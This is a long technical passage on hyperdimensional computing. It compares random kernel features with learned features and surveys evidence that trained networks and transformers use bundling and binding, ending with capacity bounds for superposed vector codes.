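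2 cos(*w* · *x* + *b*) cos(*w* · *y* + *b*) = cos(*w* · (*x* − *y*)) + cos(*w* · (*x* + *y*) + 2*b*)

The last term averages to zero because *b* is equally likely to be any angle. The other term depends only on *x* − *y*. If the components of *w* are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, that term averages to exactly the Gaussian kernel. Other distributions for *w* give other kernels, and Salomon Bochner proved that every kernel of this type has a corresponding distribution. Averaging over thousands of features therefore approximates the kernel. Later work reduced each feature to a single bit, which suits hyperdimensional hardware.

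Thomas and colleagues point out that many encodings in hyperdimensional computing approximate a kernel in this way. The consequence for the classifiers in the previous section is easy to derive. Because a prototype is a sum of codes, its dot product with a new code is the sum of that code's dot products with each training example, so

score = φ(*q*) · (φ(*x*₁) + φ(*x*₂) + …) ≈ *k*(*q*, *x*₁) + *k*(*q*, *x*₂) + …

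where φ is the encoding, *q* the new input and *k* the kernel. The classifier adds up how similar the new input is to every training example in a class, and picks the class with the highest total. Practitioners often fine-tune the prototypes by adding codes that the system got wrong to the right prototype and subtracting them from the wrong one. This changes how much each example counts, but it leaves *k* alone. Thomas and colleagues add that plain bundling, without the fine-tuning, can fail even on classes that are linearly separable.

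In Kanerva's language program, the kernel is roughly the number of matching three-letter sequences in two texts, which suits the task. A kernel can also suit its task badly. Zhao, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Hyperdimensional Computing and Kernel Methods*, describe encodings of time series that shuffle the code for each time step a different number of times. If the same event happens slightly later in one recording than in another, the recordings' codes can be nearly orthogonal, although most people would call the recordings alike. Adding components only makes the approximation to this unhelpful kernel more accurate.

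The encoding also determines how long the vectors need to be. A popular method for numerical data, position-ID encoding, gives each input position a random vector and each value a vector from a graded series. The series starts with a random vector for the lowest value, and each step flips a few more bits, never the same bit twice, until half have changed at the highest value. Neighbouring values therefore have similar vectors, and the vectors for the lowest and highest values are orthogonal. The code for an example is a record like the one for France, with positions as roles and values as fillers.

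Thomas and colleagues prove that this preserves the sum of the absolute differences between two examples, plus some crosstalk. To keep the error below a fixed *e* for *n* inputs with *m* possible values, their bound requires a dimension proportional to *n*⁴ ln(*nm*)/*e*². Going from 28 inputs to the 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 image multiplies the required dimension by more than 600,000. Under a weaker guarantee, the dimension grows only as *n*², while the error of signed random projection doesn't depend on *n*. These dimensions are certain to be enough, and shorter vectors may work in practice, but the bounds favour random projection for inputs with many components.

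### Similarities that binary vectors cannot express

Binary hypervectors can't always represent the similarities between items, even when a designer knows exactly what those similarities should be. *Understanding Hyperdimensional Computing for Parallel Single-Pass Learning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves this with three items that should each have a similarity of −1/2 to the other two. Ordinary vectors can do this with two components, as three arrows in a plane 120 degrees apart, but vectors of +1s and −1s can't do it at any length. At each position, at least two of the three items must have the same sign, so the three pairwise products add up to either 3 or −1. The similarities are the averages of these products over all positions, so their sum is at least −1 and they can't all be below −1/3.

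The vectors (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) have pairwise similarities of exactly −1/3. Random codes do worse, because if a system draws its vectors independently and combines them only by binding and shuffling, at least one of the three similarities will average zero or higher.

Yu and colleagues connect this to learning with a task that has three inputs and three labels. Suppose each input comes with its own label 40% of the time and with each of the other two labels 30% of the time. The best rule is to guess the input's own label. The prototype for label 0 is 0.4 times the code for input 0 plus 0.3 times each of the other codes, with every component rounded to +1 or −1. If input 0 has a +1 at some position and the other two have −1, the total is −0.2, and the prototype gets −1. Every prototype takes the majority value of the three codes at each position, so all three prototypes are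 the same vector, and using more data or longer vectors does not make them differ.

A system that stored the unrounded sums would still have the extra 0.1 in favour of the right label and could classify correctly, but it would need more memory. The example therefore shows a limit of fully binary systems, which hardware designers like best.

Yu and colleagues offer two fixes. The simpler one keeps binary vectors but no longer draws them independently. It draws normally distributed numbers with correlations chosen to give the desired similarities, then keeps only their signs. The correlation for a desired similarity *M* is sin(π*M*/2), the inverse of the angle rule for signed projections, so a similarity of −1/3 requires a correlation of −1/2. The other fix lets each component take more than two values, such as a few equally spaced points on a circle, and binds by adding angles. Three points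 are enough to reach a similarity of −1/2.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, the best earlier binary system had an accuracy of 89%. The correlated codes added 6.4 points, and the richer components another 1.2. Part of the gain may come from training, because the supplement to *Understanding Hyperdimensional Computing for Parallel Single-Pass Learning* also describes fitting the class vectors by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, in place of simple bundling. The correlated codes also require someone to supply the similarities. Yu and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel on the pixel values and acknowledge that their method doesn't determine which similarities suit a given task.

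### The cost of not knowing the direction

A bad choice of similarity can require a very large number of random features. Suppose that an input has 1,000 components and the answer depends on one weighted sum of them. The cosine between a random direction and the direction defined by those weights is typically about 1/√1000, or 0.03. Among 100,000 random directions, the best will have a cosine of about 0.14. The chance that any given direction exceeds 0.5 is less than one in 10⁶⁰.

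When the target is linear, a network that learns the right direction needs only one unit. A readout can also build that direction from random ones if it has enough of them. A thousand random directions span a 1,000-dimensional space, so some weighted sum of them equals the right direction. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) proves that with *d* inputs and *d*/2 or fewer random linear features, the squared error is almost certain to be at least a quarter of the target's variance, whatever the readout weights.

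The gap is much larger when the target is nonlinear. Yehudai and Shamir consider a target that is a single ReLU neuron with *d* independent, normally distributed inputs. Each random feature bends along a hyperplane perpendicular to its random direction. The readout only takes a weighted sum of the features' outputs, so it can't rotate these bends to line up with the target's. To get the squared error below 1/50, the number of features multiplied by the largest readout weight must be at least exp(*cd*)/(200*d*⁴), where *c* is a fixed constant. Either the number of features or the size of the weights must therefore grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Yehudai and Shamir conjecture that large weights would not help.

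The argument uses functions that rise and fall like a sine wave along one direction of the input space. Waves along different random directions are almost completely uncorrelated, so any given function can resemble only a tiny share of them. A moderate number of random features, chosen without knowing the target and added with moderate weights, will therefore have almost no correlation with a typical wave. But about 6*d*² ReLU neurons can produce such a wave. If random features could approximate each of those neurons, they could also approximate the wave, so there must be at least one neuron they can't approximate. Because random directions are equally likely to have any orientation, the same is true of neurons pointing in any direction.

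The theorem covers nearly every kind of fixed feature, including the outputs of a deep network with random weights. It also covers kernel methods, although in that generality it shows only that some neuron is infeasible to approximate. Its weakness is that the exponential bound applies only at high precision. With *d* inputs, the target's weight vector has length *d*³, so with 100 inputs the weighted sum is typically about a million, while the permitted error is about 0.14. A coarser fit is much easier, because polynomials of a fixed degree can approximate a ReLU to within a fixed percentage. Yehudai and Shamir also prove that wide networks can learn such polynomials in much the same way as random features do. But the size these networks need grows exponentially with the degree, and with 1,000 inputs there are 167 million cubic terms. At ordinary precision, then, the required size is a large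 power of the number of inputs, which is often just as prohibitive as an exponential.

Yehudai and Shamir's theorem was a response to several papers that had proved that very wide networks learn successfully. Those proofs showed that the inner weights hardly move from their random starting values during training, so the network is in effect a set of random features with a trained readout. Since ordinary gradient descent does learn a single ReLU neuron, these proofs must leave out something that training does.

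### How training finds the direction

The first step of gradient descent shows what random features are missing. Suppose a neuron has random weights *w*, and the target depends only on *u* · *x* for some unknown direction *u*. If the network's output starts close to zero, the step moves *w* along the average of *x* multiplied by the target value, taken over the examples that activate the neuron. Whether an example activates the neuron depends only on the part of *x* along *w*. If the inputs are normally distributed, the part of *x* perpendicular to both *u* and *w* is therefore independent of the target and the activation, and averages to zero. This leaves only a part along *u* and a part along *w*, so a neuron whose weights start with a cosine of 0.03 with *u* can turn towards *u* without searching through 1,000 dimensions.

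With *n* examples, the cancellation is imperfect and leaves noise of length roughly √(*d*/*n*). If the target has an overall upward or downward trend along *u*, the useful piece has a fixed size, and a few times *d* examples are enough to detect it. If the target is symmetric, like (*u* · *x*)², the useful piece is proportional to the cosine between *w* and *u*, which is only about 1/√*d*. Detecting it then takes around *d*² examples.

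*High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022) covers the case where the numbers of examples, inputs and neurons are all similar. After one small gradient step, the features are better than random ones but no better than the best linear fit to the raw inputs. After one sufficiently large step, they outperform a wide range of fixed kernels on some targets.

*Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022) covers targets that are polynomials in a few hidden directions. If there are *r* directions, the number of examples the network needs grows as *d*²*r*, which agrees with the rough calculation above, and the number of neurons depends on *r* and hardly at all on *d*. For a polynomial of degree *p*, a fixed kernel needs on the order of *d*ᵖ examples. With 1,000 inputs, two hidden directions and degree 4, the network needs about two million examples and the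 kernel about a trillion, ignoring constants. The guarantee holds only if the target's average curvature involves every hidden direction. Otherwise, the first gradient step gets no signal about some of them.

These results concern idealised data. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020) examines why kernels come close to neural networks on some real problems and fall far behind on others. In its model, the target depends on a few directions, and the inputs may vary more in those directions than in the rest. If they vary much more, distances between inputs already reflect the differences relevant to the target, and a fixed kernel does reasonably well. If they vary equally in all directions, the kernel has to handle the full dimension. The paper tests this by adding noise to the inputs. Random features and kernels deteriorated rapidly, while a trained network lost some accuracy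 but stayed well ahead. The benefit of learning features therefore depends on the data, and some of the apparent success of random projections may come from inputs that had already been cleaned or selected.

### When a fixed map is the better choice

The noise calculation also shows when learning features is a bad idea. If there are far fewer examples than the neuron has inputs, the first gradient step is mostly noise, and it moves the neuron's weights towards chance patterns in the sample. Fixed features avoid this problem because training adjusts only the readout. O'Shea and Rajendran (2025), in *Closed-Form Feedback-Free Learning with Forward Projection*, found that random features about matched ordinary training on medical images when there were only a handful of examples, but improved little as the number grew.

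A fixed map can also be the better choice when people already know the right similarity. Researchers have developed kernels for particular kinds of data, including one that compares time series by stretching and compressing them until their events line up. Random Fourier features can't represent such kernels, or those for strings and graphs, because the difference between two inputs has no meaning for these data. Zhao and colleagues instead use a small sample of training examples as landmarks. They compute the kernel between a new input and each landmark, rescale the resulting vector so that dot products between these vectors approximate the kernel, and apply a signed random projection. This gives an ordinary binary hypervector whose similarities follow the chosen kernel.

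This method raised accuracy over existing hyperdimensional encodings by an average of 11% for graphs and 17% for strings. Both sides of the dispute can cite this result, because it shows how much the choice of kernel matters. The random part of the method is unchanged, and the improvement comes from knowledge that people put into the kernel, plus a few landmarks from the data.

Thomas and colleagues are similarly cautious about claims that hyperdimensional systems can learn a class from one example. They note that those results came from settings where specialists could extract suitable features by hand, and they doubt that current encodings would achieve the same in other settings. They recommend that future work explore encodings that adapt to the data, which concedes much of the argument for learned features.

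The best-known fixed map in nature is in the fruit fly's sense of smell. As Thomas and colleagues describe it, the fly encodes a smell as about 50 numbers, one for each type of receptor neuron. Apparently random connections spread these numbers over some 2,000 cells, and only the most strongly activated cells stay active. The fly then learns which of these patterns to approach or avoid. Other species have similar circuits.

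The example is good evidence that a random expansion with a nonlinear step can support learning in a real animal, but it is a favourable case. Fifty dimensions are few enough for 2,000 random directions to cover reasonably well, since the closest of them to any given direction will have a cosine of about 0.45 with it. The 50 inputs are also not raw data in the way pixels are, because evolution had already determined which molecules each type of receptor responds to.

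## The case that trained networks use the same operations

A network needs a way to combine its features, even if it has to learn them first. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack one. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is expected in a symbol system, where the two thoughts are different arrangements of the same three parts. A network that only activates features for *John*, *loves* and *Mary* doesn't record who loves whom. It could have a separate unit for each whole thought, but then it would be a coincidence that anyone who can think one can also think the other. They added that a network that did represent structure would only be another way of building a symbol system.

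Smolensky's tensor products were a reply to this charge. They give each role and each filler its own pattern of activity, so a sum of bound role-filler pairs can represent who did what to whom. This proved that someone could design a network to represent structure, but not that ordinary training would produce one. McCoy, Soulos and two colleagues, one of them Smolensky, propose in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) that ordinary training does produce such networks.

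### Bundling in trained networks

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and others at the AI company Anthropic, studied a small network that compresses a list of *n* feature values, *x*, into a shorter vector *h* = *Wx*, then estimates *x* as ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*), where *W* is a learned matrix and *b* is a set of learned offsets. Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature, so *h* is a weighted sum of feature directions, which is a form of bundling. If features are rarely active, the trained network represents more of them in *h* than *h* has dimensions.

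*Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five features in a plane, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. When two neighbouring features both have the value 1, the dot product of their summed directions with either direction is 1 + cos 72° ≈ 1.31 instead of 1, and the extra 0.31 is crosstalk.

In the same pentagon, the ReLU removes the interference when only one feature is active. If feature 1 has value 1, its own readout is 1, its two neighbours read 0.31, and the two far features read −0.81. With an offset of −0.31, the ReLU sets all four absent features to zero and leaves feature 1 at 0.69, below its true value. When features 1 and 3 both have value 1, their sum points exactly along feature 2, so the network outputs a positive value for feature 2, which is absent, and zero for features 1 and 3. The scheme works only if such combinations are rare.

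This is bundling with a simple clean-up step. The main difference from hyperdimensional computing is that the directions are learned, and it isn't clear how much they resemble random ones. Having more features than dimensions forces some features to overlap, but it doesn't limit how much. So even if language models have far more features than dimensions, as *Representational Capacity* (2026) argues, its conclusion that the features must be nearly orthogonal doesn't follow.

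Measurements suggest that the overlaps are larger than they need to be. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) fine-tuned a language model with two billion weights while penalising overlap between its features. The penalty reduced overlap without significantly changing the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models align related features, so the geometry reflects how concepts are related. In small networks, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that the amount of superposition depends on weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights. So trained networks probably do bundle, but with vectors that differ systematically from random ones.

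Elhage and colleagues relied on neurons that respond to several unrelated things as evidence for superposition. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that orthogonal features also produce such neurons if their directions don't line up with individual neurons. They therefore count features as superposed only if their directions overlap and a decoder can still read the features back.

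### Computing on superposed features

In hyperdimensional computing, Kanerva uses "computing in superposition" to mean that one operation on a sum of vectors acts on all of them at once. Researchers who study trained networks usually use the phrase to mean that a layer computes more functions than it has neurons.

The standard example is the logical AND of two features that are each 0 or 1. The neuron that separated the four points in the previous section, ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), computes this AND. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features need 499,500 neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and keeps the offset of −1. The average of all the neurons whose subsets contain both feature 1 and feature 2 approximates the AND of those features. If both are active, every neuron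 in the group fires. If only feature 1 is active, a neuron in the group fires only when its subset includes another active feature. This is rare when few features are active, and averaging reduces the errors.

The number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log *m* if each of the *m* features has its own input, and roughly as √*m* if the inputs are themselves in superposition. Errors build up across many such layers, so Hänni and colleagues insert layers that push each value back towards 0 or 1, much as a clean-up memory would between decoding steps. These networks need a width of roughly *m*^(2/3) to imitate a deep logic circuit with *m* gates per layer.

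Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a lower limit on the number of neurons in a layer that must also write its results back in superposed form. Their argument is mostly counting. If changing a network's weights can make it output *m* features in any of the *m*! possible orders, the weights must hold about *m* log *m* bits. A layer with *n* neurons has about *n*² weights, so if each holds a fixed number of bits, *n* must be at least of the order of √(*m* log *m*). The same limit applies to computing *m* chosen ANDs, and they give a construction that nearly reaches it.

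At one bit per weight, a layer of 10,000 neurons could put about 4.8 million features in an arbitrary order, far fewer than the ten billion nearly orthogonal directions that 10,000 dimensions can easily hold. The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, but the number it can compute grows only about as fast as its number of weights. Hänni and colleagues' single layer computes about *m*²/2 ANDs with √*m* neurons without breaking this limit, because it computes the same complete set every time, so its weights don't have to specify a choice. Hänni and colleagues also don't count the weights that read out each result.

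Random codes are enough to compute pairwise ANDs. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyse a bundle of random vectors in which a separate threshold unit reads out the AND of each pair of features. For 10 active features out of a million, their formulas give a requirement of about 1,400 to 2,600 dimensions, depending on how one sets the threshold and counts errors. The formulas become exact only at very large sizes, so these figures are approximate.

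It is harder to establish whether training produces such computation. A small network appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traced the network's good performance to its architecture, which mixed the inputs into the target values. Without this mixing, the network did no better than one that computes 50 of the functions and ignores the rest. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) trained networks on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. This penalizes large errors much more heavily, so ignoring half the functions is no longer a good strategy, and the networks learned all 100 about equally well. Language models are trained on a different objective from either, so these experiments don't determine what happens inside them.

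Hänni and colleagues cite a study of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, as weak evidence for error correction. In that study, small changes to an activation vector barely altered the output. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites newer perturbation experiments that found error correction for particular features.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a layer with random weights supports all pairwise ANDs without any training. This makes it more plausible that training could find such a solution, since a network starts out close to one. It also weakens a common kind of evidence, because a combination such as "French and about cooking" may be readable from a model's activations even if the model never uses it.

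### Binding by matrix multiplication

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe a form of binding that seems well suited to transformers. It represents an ordered pair of vectors (*x*, *y*) as

*r* = *Ax* + *By*

where *A* and *B* are two different fixed matrices. The pair in the other order gives *Ay* + *Bx*, which is a different vector, so the order survives.

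To find out whether *x* contained a feature with direction *v*, one takes the dot product of *r* with *Av*:

*r* · *Av* = *Ax* · *Av* + *By* · *Av*

If *A* is a random rotation, it leaves dot products unchanged, so the first term equals *x* · *v*, which is roughly the strength of the feature in *x*. If *B* is an independent random rotation, *By* is nearly orthogonal to *Av*, so the second term is a small amount of crosstalk. Replacing *Av* with *Bv* gives a similar estimate of the feature's strength in *y*. Longer lists need one matrix per position, and each added position increases the crosstalk.

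This is closely related to the operations of hyperdimensional computing. Shuffling a vector's components multiplies it by an orthogonal matrix. Multiplying componentwise by *capital*, a vector of +1s and −1s, is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix of those signs. The record for France is therefore *A* × *Paris* + *B* × *euro*, where *A* and *B* are matrices. But in hyperdimensional computing the role is also a vector, so a query can return it. If training has built the role into a weight matrix, the network has no role vector to return.

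A transformer's attention heads produce something similar. After an attention layer, the residual stream at one position is roughly *x* + *A*₁*y*₁ + *A*₂*y*₂ + …, where each *y* comes from another position and each *A* belongs to a head. Wattenberg and Viégas describe each matrix as a slot in which the layer can write data for later retrieval. They list three differences between this and classic matrix binding:

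- Transformers include nonlinear steps. One of them, layer normalisation, rescales the whole vector, so the strength of one item depends on what else the vector contains.
- Each head's matrix has low rank, meaning that it can write in only some of the available directions. In GPT-2 small, a head can write in at most 64 of 768 dimensions, so it loses any feature that lies outside the part it reads.
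- Nothing guarantees that different heads' matrices are nearly orthogonal to one another or far from the identity, the matrix that leaves vectors unchanged. A matrix close to the identity would write *y* almost exactly where a reader looks for *x*.

The account predicts that sparse autoencoders will learn several directions for the same concept. These are small networks trained to rewrite another network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Suppose *x* and *y* each contain a few features from the same set of 10,000, and a layer outputs *x* + *Ay*. If *A* is random, each direction *v* is nearly orthogonal to its copy *Av*, and the two occur independently. The autoencoder will therefore learn them separately, and its dictionary will contain about 20,000 directions for 10,000 concepts. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features. A list of three items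 would produce three directions per concept.

Echoes could also mislead people who try to control a model. Suppose a layer adds to each token a transformed copy of the previous one, giving *tᵢ* + *Atᵢ*₋₁, and *v* is a feature for toxic content. A detector trained on final words that are themselves harmless might learn to detect only *Av*, because any toxicity there came from the word before. It could detect toxic text well, but subtracting *Av* would do little if the model relies more on *v* to predict the next word. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest this as a reason why the best direction for predicting a behaviour often differs from the best one for changing it. They call the analysis speculative and leave open whether echoes are common in real networks.

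### Replacing an encoder with a formula

Replacing part of a trained network with an explicit binding formula is a more direct test for binding. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) did this in *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations*, using recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a single vector. An encoder converted a sequence of up to six digits into a vector of 60 numbers, and a decoder had to reproduce the digits from it.

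McCoy and colleagues then fitted a tensor product to the encoder's vectors. The digits were the fillers, and they chose the roles, such as each digit's position from the left. Fitting produced a vector for every digit and role, along with a linear map that compressed the sum of the digit-role products to 60 numbers. The researchers fed the formula's output into the original decoder without retraining it. If the decoder still produced the right digits, the formula had captured the information the decoder needed.

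For networks that read from left to right, accuracy was above 99% when each digit's role was its position counted from both ends, 87% when it was the position from the left, and 11% when it was the position from the right. Accuracy was zero when all digits had the same role, which makes the formula a plain bundle. Tree-shaped networks matched only tree-shaped roles. No role scheme worked for networks that read in both directions, but these networks had also learned the task less well, with an accuracy of 83%.

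The task also mattered, because training led to binding when the task required it and much less otherwise. Networks trained to reverse the digits matched a scheme that binds each digit to its position counted from the right. For networks trained to sort the digits, the plain bundle did almost as well as any other scheme (89% against at most 92%), because sorting doesn't depend on the original order. Four networks trained on real sentences also came close to plain bundles of words.

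The linear map makes the formula in this experiment a form of matrix binding. For a fixed role, taking the tensor product with a filler and then applying the map is the same as multiplying the filler by a matrix that depends only on the role. The formula is therefore a sum *A*₁*f*₁ + *A*₂*f*₂ + …, as in Wattenberg and Viégas's account.

It also lets the formula assign an unrelated vector to each combination if the role vectors and filler vectors are linearly independent, so the vector for "3 in second place" may have nothing in common with the vector for "3 in fourth place". A network could then pass the test by memorising a code for every pair, without any general operation that combines role and filler.

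McCoy and colleagues addressed this in 2026 by leaving some combinations out of the fit. They fitted the formula to sentences in which *scientist* was never the subject, and it still worked for sentences in which *scientist* was the subject. A table of unrelated codes would have no entry for the new pair. They applied the method to seven language models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B, and studied one in detail on arithmetic, logic, code and language. They also edited the internal vectors. After they moved *clever* from the subject's adjective to the object's in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This is much stronger evidence than a good fit, because the formula predicted the effect of a change.

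### Sums inside GPT-2's weights

Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, looked for bundles in the trained weights of GPT-2 small. Each neuron computes a dot product between its input weights and the residual stream. If the stream is a bundle of concept vectors, the input weights of a neuron that detects any of several concepts should resemble the sum of those concepts' vectors.

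For each neuron, Knittel and colleagues built a sum of word embeddings step by step, keeping each embedding that raised the sum's cosine with the neuron's weights. They allowed only unweighted sums, because a weighted sum of enough nearly orthogonal vectors can equal any vector. In the first layer, more than 80% of neurons reached a cosine of at least 0.5. For later layers they also allowed the directions in which earlier layers write, and 30–50% of neurons in the middle layers reached 0.3. These figures describe the neurons' weights, not their activity. A cosine of 0.5 means that the sum accounts for a quarter of the squared length of the weight vector, and a cosine of 0.3 means 9%.

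Banning weighted sums doesn't fully rule out good matches by chance. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and its vectors have 768 dimensions. If the embeddings were random, the 40 that best matched any given direction would each have a cosine of about 0.12 with it, and their plain sum would have a cosine of about 0.6. Knittel and colleagues restricted their candidates more tightly, so their chance level was lower, but it is unclear by how much. Their finding that the model's matrices consist of nearly orthogonal vectors has a similar weakness, because random matrices of that size also consist of nearly orthogonal vectors.

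The content of the sums is better evidence than the cosines, because chance would not select words by meaning. One first-layer neuron matched a sum of first names such as *Chris*, *Kevin* and *Jeff*, and another matched words related to maintaining something. One second-layer neuron had a cosine of 0.91 with a combination of just two earlier neurons' outputs, far more than two chance matches could produce. Switching off a neuron that Knittel and colleagues' method linked to the word *to* made the model less likely to continue "In relation" with *to*, but had no such effect on "I was listening". They call their findings preliminary and note that they studied only one small model.

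### Attention as a memory and as unbinding

Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, compare attention with Kanerva's model of long-term memory. In Kanerva's model, writing and reading both use the storage locations near an address, so each stored pattern is weighted by the number of locations near both its address and the query. They show that this number falls approximately exponentially with the distance between the query and the pattern's address, as long as the two are fairly close.

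An attention head compares a query vector for the current position with a key vector for each position it might copy from. The content it copies is called the value. The weight of a value is proportional to the exponential of the dot product of its key with the query. Since distance between binary vectors corresponds to cosine, this formula nearly agrees with the memory's if the queries and keys have length 1 and the coefficient β, which multiplies the dot product and controls how sharply the weights fall off, matches the size of the memory's neighbourhoods. With β = 10, a value whose key has a cosine of 1 with the query gets about 150 times the weight of one whose key has a cosine of 0.5.

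Standard transformers don't meet the first condition exactly, but a variant that normalises queries and keys does. In translation models that use this variant, the trained values of β were between 10 and 25. These are among the values that are best for a 64-dimensional memory under different goals, such as storing many patterns or tolerating noisy queries. For GPT-2, Bricken and Pehlevan had to infer β indirectly and found rough agreement. They treat the comparison as only a loose guide because they derived the ideal values for random patterns, whereas a transformer learns its keys.

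The match comes mostly from the formula for attention, which people designed, and only the value of β comes from training. It also concerns retrieval from a memory, not binding. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, extends the comparison to the whole algebra. He treats keys as roles, values as fillers and queries as requests for a role, and describes attention as a soft form of unbinding that returns a weighted mixture of fillers. He expects the correspondence to be close when keys are nearly orthogonal, attention concentrates on a few positions and normalisation keeps vectors on a common scale, but acknowledges that real models only partly meet these conditions. The paper contains no experiments, so support for each part of the mapping has to come from elsewhere.

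| Part of a transformer | Counterpart in the algebra | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Bundle | True by design, since each layer adds its output |
| Attention weights | Unbinding by similarity | Similarity search is part of the design; Bricken and Pehlevan match it to a memory |
| Keys and values | Roles and fillers | Analogy |
| Rotation of queries and keys by position | Shuffling | Analogy, though both operations preserve dot products |
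| Mixed-up variables in reasoning | Crosstalk | Untested prediction |

If attention used raw dot products as weights, keys would act exactly as roles do in Smolensky's tensor product scheme. The output for a query *q* would be the sum of *vⱼ*(*kⱼ* · *q*) over all positions *j*, where *kⱼ* is a key and *vⱼ* a value. Adding up the tensor products of all the keys and values and unbinding the sum with *q* gives the same result. But a standard transformer never forms this sum of tensor products. It keeps each position's key and value as separate vectors, and the exponential gives disproportionate weight to the best matches. Because keys and values are not bound together at this stage, attention is more like looking something up in a table than taking a record apart.

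### What would make it more than a redescription

Any vector is a sum of other vectors, and attention outputs weighted sums by definition. Calling the residual stream a bundle and attention unbinding therefore doesn't predict anything by itself. To be testable, the view has to predict behavior that a network working in some other way wouldn't show.

This account predicts that any filler can combine with any role, so a formula fitted to some pairs should also work for pairs left out of the fit. Moving a filler from one role to another should require the same operation for every filler, subtracting *A*₁*f* and adding *A*₂*f*. McCoy and colleagues' 2026 experiments support both predictions in the cases they examined. Their earlier results show that the method can fail when it uses the wrong roles.

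If attention heads bind with matrices, a sparse autoencoder's dictionary should contain echo features, which are other features' directions transformed by a head's matrix. To test this, one can read a head's matrix from the model's weights, apply it to each direction in the dictionary, and check whether the results are also in the dictionary more often than they would be for a random matrix of the same rank. Finding many duplicate features that no head's matrix could account for would count against the hypothesis.

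Errors should also follow the pattern of crosstalk. Dhayalkar proposes measuring how well a model recovers one filler as the number of bound pairs increases and as the pairs become more alike. If the pairs are stored in a bundle, recovery should get gradually worse as more are added. If the model instead marks an entity and its attribute with a shared label (a binding ID), its mistakes should depend on which labels are similar, not on which fillers are.

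These tests all concern binding in general. If a network uses the self-inverse multiplication that Kanerva favours, it should also be able to reverse its associations without having learned the reverse, because the same mapping works in both directions. A learned matrix would usually need a separate inverse, so this ability would be evidence for self-inverse multiplication in particular.

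## How much one vector can store

To test whether a trained network keeps its pairs in a bundle, we need to know how quickly crosstalk should build up, which we can calculate for random codes. Suppose a system has *m* symbols, each with a random vector of *d* components that are +1 or −1, and stores *s* of the symbols by adding their vectors. To check whether a symbol is in the bundle, we take the dot product of the bundle with that symbol's vector. If the symbol is there, its own vector contributes exactly *d*. The other stored vectors contribute small stray dot products, whose sum is the crosstalk. The simplest rule is to count the symbol as present if the total dot product exceeds *d*/2.

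### A guarantee for every possible set

Thomas and colleagues analyse this test using incoherence. Codes of equal length are μ-incoherent if the cosine of any two different codes is in the range from −μ to μ. If the codes are 1/(2*s*)-incoherent, the test correctly decodes every set of up to *s* symbols.

The proof has two cases. If the symbol is absent, the total is a sum of at most *s* crosstalk terms, each no larger than *d*/(2*s*), so it can reach *d*/2 only if every term is at its limit. If the symbol is present, it contributes *d*, and at most *s* − 1 crosstalk terms subtract from that, so the total is at least *d*/2 + *d*/(2*s*).

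Random codes meet the condition only with some probability. For a single pair, the chance of a cosine of at least μ in either direction is at most 2 exp(−μ²*d*/2). There are fewer than *m*²/2 pairs, so with μ = 1/(2*s*) the chance that any pair fails is at most

*m*² exp(−*d*/(8*s*²))

With 10,000 components and 1,000 symbols, the bound on the probability of failure is 0.3% for sets of 8, so the codes almost certainly work for every such set. The bound is 20% for sets of 9. For sets of 10 it is 3.7, which guarantees nothing, since a probability can't exceed 1. A more exact calculation helps only a little. About 15 of the 499,500 pairs of codes should have a cosine beyond 1/24, so the condition for sets of 12 is almost sure to fail. Because *s* is squared in the exponent, doubling the size of the sets takes four times as many components.

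### The typical set

The limit of eight items for 10,000 components comes from a proof that assumes all the stray terms have the same sign. With random codes, their signs are random and they mostly cancel. Each stray dot product has variance *d*, so the sum of *s* of them has a standard deviation of √(*sd*). For 100 items that is 1,000, and the threshold is 5,000 away, or five standard deviations. The chance of misjudging any one symbol is about 3 in 10 million, and the chance of getting all 1,000 right is about 99.97%. Thomas and colleagues' formal bound on the chance that crosstalk reaches the threshold for some absent symbol, 2*m* exp(−*d*/(8*s*)), is 0.75% here. The exponent now contains *s* instead of *s*², so the dimension only has to grow in proportion to the number of items.

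The two answers differ because the guarantee for 8 items covers every set, including one picked by somebody who has seen the codes and wants the test to fail. The figure for 100 items assumes that nobody consulted the codes when choosing the set. For a typical symbol, the 20 other codes closest to it have an average cosine with it of about 0.024. A bundle of those 20 gives it crosstalk of about 4,800, and adding one or two more close codes would make the test report a symbol that isn't there. There are more than 10¹³⁹ sets of 100 symbols, so even a tiny failure rate leaves a vast number of bad ones, but a system that chooses sets for unrelated reasons will hardly ever store one.

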